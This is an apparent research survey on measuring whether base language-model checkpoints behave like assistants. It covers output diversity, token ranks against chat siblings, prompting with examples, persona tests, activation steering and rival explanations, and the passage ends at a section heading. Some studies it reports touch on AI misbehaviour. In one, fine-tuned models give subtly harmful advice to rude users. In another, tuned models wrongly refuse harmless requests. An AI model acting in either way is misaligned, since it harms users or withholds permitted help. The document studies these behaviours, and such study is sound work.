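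In *BARE* (2025), the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 70B covered 19 of 20 possible topics across 500 generated newsgroup posts, while the chat model covered 14. On one coding task, the base checkpoint's outputs were less varied than the chat model's because it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt. Adding examples to get a base checkpoint to respond may therefore reduce the variety a tester wants to measure.

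Part of the difference in diversity between base and chat models comes from the chat template. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested chat models both on the story-completion prompts given to their base checkpoints and on a request inside a chat template. The chat models were already less diverse than the base checkpoints on the completion prompts, and the template typically reduced their diversity further. Comparing a base checkpoint on plain text with a chat model in a template would therefore mix the template's effect with that of post-training. Base checkpoints also often produced repetitive text or something other than a story, so the researchers had to supply opening words. Repetitive text has very low entropy, so a checkpoint stuck in a loop can look as predictable as a chat model.

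Random choices are a useful test of variety because the correct distribution is known. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 base checkpoints and several post-trained versions of them for a random integer between 0 and 10. Even the 70-billion-parameter post-trained models strongly favoured 7, while the base checkpoints came much closer to an even spread.

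The tester can express the result as an effective number of choices, as with the branching factor. An even spread over the 11 integers has an entropy of log 11, or 2.40 nats, which gives 11 effective choices. If a model picks 7 half the time and the other ten numbers equally often, its entropy is 1.84 nats, which gives 6.3 effective choices. Each number should come from a fresh prompt, because the same models chose much more evenly when they wrote a whole sequence of numbers with the earlier ones in context. The tester should also report how many outputs contained a valid number, because a base checkpoint may continue the instruction instead of answering it.

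Chatbot text in the training corpus might also narrow the range of styles a base model produces. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the style of model output with that of human writing along several dimensions. OpenAI's davinci-002, which the paper describes as the last model not trained on synthetic text from earlier language models, matched human style very well, but the base version of the newer Llama 3.1 matched it best overall. Training on more recent text evidently doesn't necessarily make a checkpoint's style less human, but these two models differ in too many ways to show whether chatbot text has any effect.

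### Low entropy from competence or an easy prompt

A good text predictor is less uncertain than a bad one, so a large base checkpoint can have lower entropy than a small one without being more like an assistant. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that, under certain conditions, a converged model's average entropy on its training text equals its training loss.

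The proof is short. A language model gives each token *v* a score *z*(*v*), and its log-probability is

log *p*(*v*) = *z*(*v*) − log *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the end of training, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 should not change the loss. This is only possible if the average score of the tokens that actually come next equals the average score the model expects from its own predictions. Since log *Z* is the same in both cases, the average of −log *p* is also the same. Averaged over the real tokens, it is the loss. Averaged over the model's predictions, it is the entropy.

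Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, where larger models had lower loss and therefore lower entropy. The rule applies to entropy along real text, whereas the branching factor uses text that the model writes itself, so a tester can't calculate one from the other. The rule is still a good reason not to rank base checkpoints of different sizes by entropy alone.

The same theory applies to distilled checkpoints, such as the smaller Gemma 2 models. A student trained to match its teacher's probabilities should have higher entropy than the teacher on average, by exactly the remaining mismatch between them. It could therefore pick up assistant-like behavior from the teacher and still have fairly varied outputs.

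Easy prompts can hide the difference between base and chat models. When Yang and colleagues gave models science and mathematics questions with five worked examples, at a temperature of 0.6, the Llama base checkpoints had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.35, and their chat versions had 1.28 and 1.31. The worked examples and the low temperature left little uncertainty for post-training to remove.

The 70B base checkpoint's answers were less consistent than the chat model's, even though the two had nearly equal branching factors. The accuracy of single answers had a standard deviation of 27.8 points for the base checkpoint and 16.4 points for the chat model. The base checkpoint was also more sensitive to looser sampling: with the temperature raised to 1 and no cut-off, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the chat model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A tester who can see the outputs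 but not the probabilities could use this sensitivity as a substitute for entropy, but only a very rough one, because the 8B chat model also lost about a fifth of its accuracy under the same change.

*Intern-S1* (2025) reports an entropy of only 0.19 for a base model on mathematics prompts before reinforcement learning, slightly more than for a model derived from a chat model. If the unit is nats, that is a branching factor of about 1.2, the same as the lowest values for Llama chat models. The base model might have seen a lot of instruction data, or it might just be good at mathematics, where each step of a solution often determines the next. Measuring the same checkpoint's entropy on stories and bare requests would help distinguish these explanations.

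Differences in competence and format can also bias comparisons that use a quality score. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) acknowledges that the base and chat models it compares differ in competence as well as post-training. It also used plain text for the base model and a template for the chat model, so the judge may have marked down the base model's outputs for missing formatting.

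### The missing comparison

The claim that instruction data in pretraining makes a base checkpoint's outputs less varied is inferred from comparisons between base and chat models. The most direct test would compare two base checkpoints that differ only in whether their pretraining included instruction data, but no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured entropy or sample diversity this way.

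This is a reasonable inference because mid-training data often includes text in instruction format, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. Zucchet and Linderman found that fine-tuning data has low entropy and that, during fine-tuning, entropy fell on all the text they tested. In the Olmo 3 family, models trained from the base checkpoint with only reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity, while supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this large loss to the narrow source of the data. Their chat model regained some of the diversity when it was then trained on data from a wider range of sources.

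But pretraining dilutes instruction data far more than fine-tuning does. A checkpoint could learn from the mixture to answer instructions in a narrow way and still continue stories as freely as before, so an average over many tasks would show only a small change. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with instruction-augmented web text would suit a test of this because it already has a control model trained without the added pairs.

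### Ranking the chat model's tokens

Variety measures how narrow the checkpoint's predictions are, but not whether they resemble an assistant's. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the base checkpoint's predictions with the chat model's token by token. They had the chat model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base checkpoint the question and the chat model's answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

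They sorted the positions into three groups. A position is "unshifted" if the chat model's token is also the base checkpoint's top choice, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Elsewhere the paper gives the shifted share as 5% to 7% for three pairs of 7B models, including this one, so the exact figure is uncertain.

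Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of apologies and safety warnings. Words that stated facts were mostly unshifted. The differences were also concentrated at the start of responses. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked within the base checkpoint's top five predictions on average, and the base checkpoint's probability for it kept rising. Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches an assistant's style and that its knowledge comes from pretraining.

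To see how the count works, suppose the chat model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and replies "Sure! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The ranks in this example are invented.

| Token in the chat model's answer | Rank in the base checkpoint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 240 | Shifted |
| ! | 2 | Marginal |
| The | 2 | Marginal |
| capital | 1 | Unshifted |
| of | 1 | Unshifted |
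| Australia | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | 1 | Unshifted |
| Canberra | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | 1 | Unshifted |

Six of the nine positions are unshifted (67%), two are marginal (22%) and one is shifted (11%). The base checkpoint can evidently produce the answer, but it would almost never begin with "Sure". When it generates text on its own, it might write another quiz question and never reach "Canberra".

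The share of unshifted tokens overstates how similarly the two models behave, because the base checkpoint always continues from the chat model's text and never from its own choices. Even with agreement at 77.7% of positions, the chance that the two models' top choices match for ten tokens in a row is only about 8%, if the positions are independent. Many tokens are also easy for any language model to predict. If the prompt asks for Australia's capital, few models would fail to predict "Australia" after "The capital of". Running the same test on human-written answers would show how much agreement to expect from ordinary text.

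Ranks also don't show how large the probabilities are. A token ranked fourth may have a probability of 15% in an uncertain prediction but 0.01% in a confident one. It's therefore useful to also report the base checkpoint's probability for each chat token, as Lin and colleagues did.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) used the same criterion, calling a position "alignment-related" if the chat model's token ranks below third in the base checkpoint's predictions. These were largely the positions where the base checkpoint was uncertain. When Llama 2 70B was compared with its chat version on GSM8K, the two models' top choices differed at more than 90% of the positions where the base checkpoint gave its own top token a probability below 0.1. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 included over 80% of the alignment-related ones but made up only 11% of all positions.

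The distance between the models is connected to the branching factor. If a new base checkpoint puts most of its probability on one token at the points where Llama 2 was uncertain, especially at the start of a reply, it may have learned how assistants begin their replies. The tester should check which token it is, since it could just as easily be the start of another question.

### Two reasons for a small distance

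The distance between a base checkpoint and its chat model depends on both models. In the Australian example, the shifted share could fall to zero if a different base checkpoint, trained on many chatbot dialogues, ranked "Sure" second. It could also fall to zero with the same base checkpoint if lighter post-training produced a chat model that replies only "The capital of Australia is Canberra," because all of those tokens could easily rank in the base checkpoint's top three. The base checkpoint would be more like an assistant only in the first case.

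Post-training varies in strength, as measured by how much it lowers the branching factor. In Yang and colleagues' story-writing test, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 by 42.3% at 7 billion parameters but by only 14.9% at 13 billion. In another developer's series of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference tuning lowered it slightly further, to 2.17.

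A tester can remove the sibling's influence by using several base checkpoints to score one fixed set of answers from a single chat model. Any difference in the results then comes from the base checkpoints. If their tokenizers differ, ranks are not comparable, but the total log-probability of each answer divided by its number of characters still is. The test should also include human-written answers to the same questions, because a larger checkpoint will usually predict any fluent text better. An unusual preference for the chatbot's answers over the human ones would be a stronger sign of instruction data than a small distance between a checkpoint and its own sibling.

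### Prompting with a few examples

If a base checkpoint already has the knowledge and mainly lacks the style, a prompt might be able to supply the style. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that leaves the weights unchanged. Its prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant, then gives three fixed questions with carefully written answers. The answers open in a friendly way, list their points and close with a summary.

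They tested it on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the responses to 200 harmful ones for safety. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
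| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With URIAL, two of the three base checkpoints outscored their own chat versions. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plain examples and no description of an assistant. The judge may reward style regardless of content, but the score for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL. Either the prompt drew out more of the facts stored in the checkpoint, or the judge rated polished answers as more accurate than they were. Human raters agreed with the GPT-based judgments in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, which supports the ranking in general but doesn't show which explanation is right.

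The safety score depended especially on the prompt. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 for safety with no examples, 4.29 with URIAL's three and 4.97 with eight. One of the three examples showed a considerate response to a question about torturing a friend, and the prompt's description of the assistant mentioned that it can refuse controversial requests. The eight-example version added another safety example. A tester who wants to know whether a checkpoint refuses by itself has to leave out the safety examples and the mention of refusal.

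The gains of about 1.4 points for the two Llama checkpoints are a large elicitation gap, and may understate it, because the condition without examples already put the instruction in a Markdown-style template that Lin and colleagues had chosen for its good results. They also state that none of the three base checkpoints had been tuned on instruction data. If that is right, a good prompt can bring a base checkpoint close to a chat model's scores without such tuning, so a high URIAL score is poor evidence of instruction contamination.

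## How easily the checkpoint takes on and drops the assistant persona

Chat models normally write in the assistant persona, a helpful AI character. A prompt such as URIAL's can supply an assistant's style, so the tester should check which persona a base checkpoint writes in when the prompt doesn't specify one. The tester should also measure how much prompting it takes to bring out the assistant persona, and how much it takes to replace it with another.

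How a checkpoint answers questions, whether it calls itself an AI, and whether it can write as another character need separate tests. A checkpoint could answer every question like an encyclopedia without ever calling itself an AI, and one that calls itself an AI when asked could still write convincingly as a pirate.

### Who speaks by default

The prompt for the first test should imply a speaker without identifying one. "Who are you?" works, but an unfinished self-description such as "My name is" or "I work as a" suits a text predictor better. The tester samples a few hundred continuations and counts how many speakers are human, how many call themselves an AI, how many give the name of a commercial chatbot, and how many continuations have no clear speaker.

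Third-person mentions of an AI need a separate count because a checkpoint may write a lot about chatbots without writing as one. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted both these mentions and text written as an AI in two models with checkpoints saved throughout training, Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 1B. The prompts covered ten topics about inner life, such as consciousness, in five forms each, including a plain question-and-answer layout and a story about a chatbot. Each checkpoint produced 25 continuations per prompt, or 1,250 in total.

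Across 34 Pythia checkpoints, 62 of 42,500 continuations (0.15%) appeared to come from a speaker who called itself an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental, so the true rate was practically zero.

OLMo 2's pretraining text is more recent and includes some chatbot transcripts. Its base checkpoints mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of continuations, but the speaker seldom claimed to be one. The speaker did so in only 0.8% of continuations in the plain question-and-answer layout. Story prompts produced 74% of all such claims, which shows that the checkpoints could portray a chatbot when a story called for one.

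| OLMo 2 1B | Speaker calls itself an AI, raw text | Speaker calls itself an AI, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 1.8% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 31.1% |
| After preference tuning | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| Final chat model | 5.2% | 33.8% |

The base rate is probably low because the chatbot text was spread so thinly. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, a public corpus that Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. At these rates, the phrase would have appeared about 1,100 times in four trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1,700 times in one pass through the 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. Since the totals are similar, the phrase's concentration probably matters more than its total count, although fine-tuning also has the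 advantage of coming last. These figures don't measure the effect of putting dense instruction data into mid-training. OLMo 2 1B is also much smaller than most of the checkpoints people want to test.

Counting denials of consciousness is a poor substitute for counting self-descriptions, because a character in ordinary text can answer "no" to a strange question about its inner life without being an AI. In the plain layout, the OLMo base checkpoint denied having an inner life in 41.2% of continuations and the fine-tuned model in 44.0%, so the two look almost the same by this measure.

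A checkpoint that calls itself ChatGPT has presumably seen text about ChatGPT, but the name doesn't show where its training data came from. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, an online survey of 102 chat models, asked each model in English and Chinese who it was, and searched the responses for the names of models and companies. Either 36 or 38 models (the post gives both numbers) named a different model on at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 named ChatGPT or DeepSeek only in Chinese.

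A model may identify itself as another company's chatbot because its developer trained it on that company's model outputs. It may also do so because ChatGPT was for a long time the best-known AI assistant on the web, which made that name a likely answer. A commenter says that some models with training data from before 2022 call themselves Siri or Alexa if their fine-tuning gives them no name. Base checkpoints could name the wrong chatbot for the same reasons, and testing them in more than one language would be wise.

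The survey left out 25 models because every available hosting service added a hidden system prompt. An interface could also add one to a base checkpoint's input, so running the weights directly is safer. The question should also not suggest an answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both said they were Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were.

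If a model could recognise its own text, that would be a stronger sign that it has a settled identity. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can recognise text they generated, but base models can't. The paper argues that these models are actually recognising the assistant character, so a base checkpoint that could recognise its own text would be worth investigating.

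### The elicitation gap

To find out how much prompting it takes to bring out the assistant, a tester can use the elicitation gap, the prompted score minus the bare score. Here are three invented checkpoints, scored by the share of instructions they answer:

| Checkpoint | Bare prompts | Helpful prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 90% | 75 points |
| B | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| C | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

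With the helpful prompt, A and B look almost equally good at being assistants, but A depends on that prompt and B hardly needs it. The gap between scores with and without the prompt separates them. A high score on bare prompts marks an assistant-like checkpoint, since the right prompt can make a plain text predictor answer too. The gap is not enough by itself, because C has the same gap as B and can barely answer at all, so the two scores should always appear together.

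Older base checkpoints could have large gaps, as with LLaMA's answering scores and Pythia's refusals.

Chat models can have large gaps too, which complicates the comparison. The final OLMo 2 1B chat model called itself an AI in 33.8% of continuations with its chat template and 5.2% without it. The base checkpoint's rate of 1.8% is far below the chat model's rate with the template but fairly close to its rate without it. The sibling should therefore also be tested on raw text, as with output diversity.

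A single gap depends heavily on which helpful prompt the tester picked. The tester can learn more by increasing the help in steps: the bare instruction, then plain role labels, then a sentence describing a helpful assistant, then one example, then three. The tester can then report the score at each step and the first step at which the checkpoint answers, say, 90% of the instructions. To keep the results comparable, every checkpoint should get the same prompts, because choosing the best one for each checkpoint inflates the gap. The examples also shouldn't demonstrate the behaviour under test, such as a refusal or an introduction as an AI.

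### Learning to answer from responses alone

Training can also show how little a checkpoint still has to learn to act as an assistant. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) introduces Response Tuning, which is ordinary instruction tuning with the requests removed. The model sees only a marker for the assistant's turn and then a response, such as a three-day itinerary for Paris without the request for it. At test time, the model gets a real request before the marker, which never happened during this training.

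They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using the responses from three public instruction datasets. Human raters then judged the outputs for 805 instructions. These are the shares of Llama's outputs that they rated excellent:

| Source of the training responses | Ordinary instruction tuning | Response Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (52,000 responses) | 97% | 91% |
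| Dolly (15,000) | 91% | 79% |
| LIMA (1,000) | 91% | 82% |

The raters rejected about 95% of the outputs from the untuned Llama checkpoint. Tuning on a thousand responses, with no requests paired to them, was therefore enough to turn a checkpoint that nearly always failed into one that usually succeeded. When people compared this method directly with ordinary instruction tuning, they most often called it a tie. Those who had a preference usually chose instruction tuning, partly because its models used formats that suited the request better.

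The models also learned when to refuse. An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests. Each refusal included a description of the kind of request being declined. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on full request-response pairs, although they needed more examples to do so. Both groups wrongly refused harmless requests at similar rates. A model can only learn this way if it already connects a description such as "I can't help with weapons" to requests about weapons.

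A prompt had much the same effect as the training. An and colleagues deleted the questions from the examples in the URIAL prompt, leaving only the answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B scored about as well with this version as with the original.

An and colleagues conclude that models learn to process instructions during pretraining, and that tuning mainly shows them what a response looks like. The experiment supports this well, but it doesn't identify which pretraining text was responsible. It could have been question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange, or instruction data that a developer added. All four checkpoints are also recent enough that their pretraining data could include chatbot text. Repeating the experiment on a checkpoint trained on text from before ChatGPT, such as Pythia, would help to separate these explanations.

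Gemma 2 9B shows why a checkpoint's default behavior and how easily it adopts the assistant persona need separate tests. Its base checkpoint used a chatbot's phrasing to refuse harmful requests in the 2024 refusal study, but the raters in this study rejected 94% of its untuned outputs. The two studies apply different standards, and a rater may well reject an output that answers the question and then rambles on. Still, a checkpoint can evidently have one of an assistant's habits while being far from acting as an assistant in general.

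### Getting the checkpoint out of the assistant's voice

A checkpoint that keeps writing as an assistant when the text calls for someone else is a bad text predictor, even if it scores well on every test so far. To measure this, the tester gives it texts in which an assistant would be out of place and counts how often it writes like one anyway. Three kinds of text cover most of these failures.

In the first test, the checkpoint writes as the user, continuing a conversation with plain role labels that ends where the user's next message should begin. In the second, it writes a hostile character, such as a landlord in a story who despises his tenant. In the third, it writes a document with no dialogue, such as the opening of a will or a shipping forecast. Starting these texts for the checkpoint to continue is better than instructing it to write them, because a checkpoint that doesn't follow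 instructions would fail for a reason unrelated to the persona.

Suppose the conversation is about a cancelled train, and it's the user's turn.

| Output | Classification |
|---|---|
| is there a later one that stops at york | Stays the user |
| Of course! Here are three later trains. | Returns to the assistant |
| York York York York | Broken text |

Signs that the checkpoint has returned to the assistant persona include offering help nobody asked for, answering its own question, introducing itself as an AI, and adding a moral warning that the character wouldn't give. Some of these also appear in human writing, where a landlord may soften for the sake of the plot or a recipe blogger may invite questions. The tester should therefore also score human-written continuations of the same texts and subtract the rate of these signs in them from the checkpoint's rate.

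Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these tasks on a large scale in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They wanted realistic simulated users for testing chatbots. They had seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families write the next human turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and real chats with AI models.

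MAUVE measured how closely the results matched human writing, with a score of 1 meaning that the two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The larger base checkpoints scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the three collections with published scores, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

The post-trained siblings failed as simulated users by revealing too much at once. In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened with a greeting, the human and the base checkpoint only returned it, but the post-trained model immediately stated its preferences for the trip. An annotating model found 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message from post-trained models, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 from base checkpoints and 0.9 from people. Kang and colleagues caution that these counts exaggerate the difference,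 because post-trained models repeat the list's wording while base checkpoints paraphrase it, and paraphrases are harder for the annotator to spot.

The two groups also had different prompts. The base checkpoints continued the conversation, while the post-trained models were told to simulate the user. That instruction may explain some of the gap, because a cooperative model could take it as a reason to get through the whole list.

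Alibaba had put instruction data into pretraining since at least Qwen2, and Qwen2.5 base checkpoints answered every bare mathematics question in the template experiments. Yet the 14-billion-parameter base checkpoints of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were among those that scored at least 0.95 at writing human turns. They also matched the order of requests and replies in human conversations about as closely as Mistral's 24-billion-parameter checkpoint did. Qwen's instruction data apparently didn't stop these checkpoints from writing as somebody else, so a tester can't infer a loss of other voices from a high answering rate, or the reverse.

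When a checkpoint plays a character other than the user, a yes-or-no count of returns to the assistant persona can miss partial ones. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used three labels for chat models told to play 275 roles. A model that fully plays a lawyer never mentions being an AI. One that partly plays a lawyer offers legal advice but says that it is a language model. The third label is for models that refuse or ignore the role. The partial label would be useful for base checkpoints, because a checkpoint playing a hostile landlord might insult the tenant and then recommend a mediation service, as an assistant would.

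Searching for "AI" would also miss a lot. When Šekrst told the final OLMo 2 1B chat model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by the river and birdsong. When it was asked for a fictional AI's diary, only about half of the entries contained anything about being an AI. This small model lost its AI identity when the type of text changed, without any pressure to do so.

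### The Assistant Axis in base checkpoints

The outputs show when a checkpoint writes like an assistant, but not whether the assistant persona already exists inside it. Lu and colleagues looked for it in activation vectors, where the 2024 refusal study had found its refusal direction. They averaged the vectors of a chat model's responses in its normal voice, and did the same for its responses in each role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

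*a* = (average for the normal voice) − (average over all roles).

Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards the assistant's end of this direction, and others such as ghost and hermit lie towards the opposite end. To steer a model, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of *a* to its activation vectors at every token while it generated text.

The base-model experiment used the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base checkpoints. The prompts were unfinished self-descriptions, including "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Each combination of prompt and steering strength had 400 completions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each completion and then sorted it into one of eight to ten categories.

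When the base checkpoint was steered towards the assistant, its speakers more often described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and called themselves friendly or kind. Religious purposes became much less common. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant persona mostly derives from helpful human characters the base checkpoint had already learned, and that it picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

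This fits what Šekrst found in a much smaller model. It also suggests that a search for AI self-descriptions could miss an early form of the assistant persona, since the closest thing to an assistant in a base checkpoint may be a helpful consultant with a human name.

The prompts may have favoured this result, though. "My job is to" is how people talk about their work, and few documents contain an AI that introduces itself this way. A prompt such as "I was developed by" might have led the checkpoint to speak as a machine more often. Steering also shows only what happens when someone pushes the model along a direction, not where the checkpoint normally lies. To measure the default, a tester could record the base checkpoint's activation vectors while it responds to bare prompts and compare their position along the axis with its sibling's. If the two were close, that would suggest the base checkpoint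 is an assistant by default.

### The persona selection account

These results fit a broader theory of pretraining and post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting what somebody will write requires modeling that person. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. The idea is older than the essay, which names it and collects the evidence. An early way to make a base model act as an assistant was to begin the prompt with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully.

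Some of the evidence comes from models' internals. Marks and colleagues point out that tools for reading a base model's internal features usually still work after post-training, and that features for traits such as sarcasm respond both to people in pretraining text and to the Assistant. They also cite the axis found by Lu and colleagues.

If this account is right, a base checkpoint has no fixed speaker. Who speaks after an ambiguous opening depends on who usually speaks after similar openings in the training text. Chatbot dialogues in that text should make an AI speaker more likely after prompts that resemble them, and so shrink the elicitation gap for those prompts. They should have little effect on how the checkpoint continues a shipping forecast, because it can still write as other speakers. The Qwen checkpoints' ability to write user turns well is consistent with this.

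The account fits almost any result, which is a weakness. Whether or not a checkpoint answers bare questions, one can attribute the result to who appeared in its training text, assistants or other people. When chat models behave in ways no person would, as when one version of Claude contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, Marks and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but it makes the account hard to refute. They also say they don't know how completely the account explains an assistant's behaviour. The document test can provide a sharper check, because offers of help in the middle of wills and forecasts, where the training text had no such speaker, would be hard to explain as the choice of a plausible character.

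*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that may conflict with the persona selection account. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which included a helpful character who gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model's ordinary assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. On a simple reading of persona selection, a story about one person's reaction to insults should teach the model about that person and leave the Assistant unchanged.

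The Assistant absorbed traits more readily from characters who resembled it, and the researchers saw the same effect when they used example conversations to bring out different personas in fine-tuned base models. The characters therefore don't seem to be fully separate, so stories about helpful humans in a base checkpoint's training text could shape the eventual assistant even if that text contained no chatbots. The persona selection account could accommodate this if the model learns about types of people as well as individuals, but its predictions would then be less precise.

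### An assistant's voice from the start of pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) builds on the persona selection account. If post-training can only assemble the assistant from characters the model already knows, developers might do better to put the right character into the pretraining text. The researchers had a chat model write short comments on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each comment follows a marker for the assistant and evaluates the preceding text in the first person, using a written set of values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text.

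They trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, only in mid-training, at both times, or not at all, and gave them all the same post-training. The models that had seen the comments from the start followed the written values more closely and chose the risky option less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding the comments in mid-training was enough to make models resist attempts to get harmful answers, but had little effect on their choices in the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller trial with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 19 points in the main one.

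The comparison is well controlled because the early and late versions learned from exactly the same tokens. The result fits poorly with a simple form of persona selection, which predicts that the amount of evidence about a character matters but its timing doesn't. However, the benefits shrank when the post-training data didn't match the persona, and the same model wrote both the comments and the matching post-training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a familiar writing style.

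Minder and colleagues report these results for post-trained models, so they don't show how the base checkpoints behave. The training design suggests that the comments should teach a checkpoint to express opinions as an assistant but not to answer instructions, because they respond to documents and contain no user requests. The training also excluded the assistant marker from the loss, so the model never learned to write the marker and switch to the assistant's voice on its own.

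These are the results to expect from three kinds of pretraining text, if the persona selection account is roughly right:

| Pretraining text | Speaker by default | Bringing out the assistant | Dropping the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human writing | Usually a person | Takes a description or examples | Easy |
| Human writing and many chatbot dialogues | Often an AI, if the prompt resembles a chat | Takes little or no help | Easy in texts unlike a chat |
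| Human writing and the synthetic comments | Usually a person | The marker brings out the voice, but not necessarily answers | Easy without the marker |

Anyone who relied on a single test could misread the result in the last row. In a template with the same marker, the checkpoint might speak as a principled assistant and ignore the question, but on bare prompts it would look like any other text predictor. Minder and colleagues have released their pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers can check this.

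## Telling instruction data apart from other causes

A positive test shows that a checkpoint gives high probability to the kind of text an assistant would write, but not where it learned to do this. Instruction data is one explanation, though other causes can produce many of the same results.

### Rival causes

A more capable model is better at working out what kind of document a prompt comes from, so it may answer more questions because it predicts text better. Forums and quiz sites also put answers after questions, so a model can learn to answer questions from text written entirely by people.

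Role labels in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on several kinds of data, including ordinary web documents. For the models with standard pretraining, they put "Instruction:" and "Answer:" labels around the prompts. They read through the outputs and found that all the models responded reasonably well, with few degenerate outputs. They didn't try the same prompts without labels, so how much the labels helped is unknown.

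Safety filtering might raise the refusal rate without teaching a checkpoint to answer anything. Chatbot text on the web, which has increased, could affect all five tests. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, an analysis of 490,000 English-language pages, reports that words such as "delve" and "tapestry" have become more common since ChatGPT's release. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes how the corpus of that name was made, reports a steep increase in a rough proxy for synthetic text in recent crawls. However, neither measure counts dialogues.

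These are the results to expect if each cause acted alone:

| Cause | Bare prompts | Chat templates | Refusals | Variety | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | Answers questions and commands | Uses the sibling's markers, if the data had them | Only if the data included refusals | Low on requests, normal on stories | Helpful, but an AI only if the data said so |
| Greater capability | Answers more complete questions, continues cut-off ones | Adapts to any clear layout | Tells harmful requests from harmless ones | Lower on all text | Plays any character well |
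| Question-and-answer pages | Answers questions, continues many commands | Plain labels work as well as markers | Few, and blunt | Low on factual questions | A human expert or forum user |
| Role labels in the prompt | Low answering rate | High rate with any labels | More with labels | Lower with labels | An assistant only with labels |
| Filtering | Little change | Little change | More refusals or warnings | Little change | Fewer hostile characters |
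| Chatbot text on the web | Answers prompts that resemble a chat | Knows plain labels, rarely special tokens | Chatbot-like wording | Stock phrases after chat-like prompts | Sometimes an AI, often ChatGPT |

Nobody has tested most of these predictions, and several causes usually act together. The rows for instruction data and chatbot text are the hardest to tell apart because both kinds of text contain requests followed by an assistant's replies.

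Following commands is better evidence that a checkpoint was trained on instruction data than answering questions is. Thousands of ordinary web pages include "What is the capital of Australia?" followed by an answer, but few include "Rewrite this sentence in the past tense" followed by the rewritten sentence. Reporting one combined rate for questions and commands hides this difference.

### Models trained on text from before chatbots

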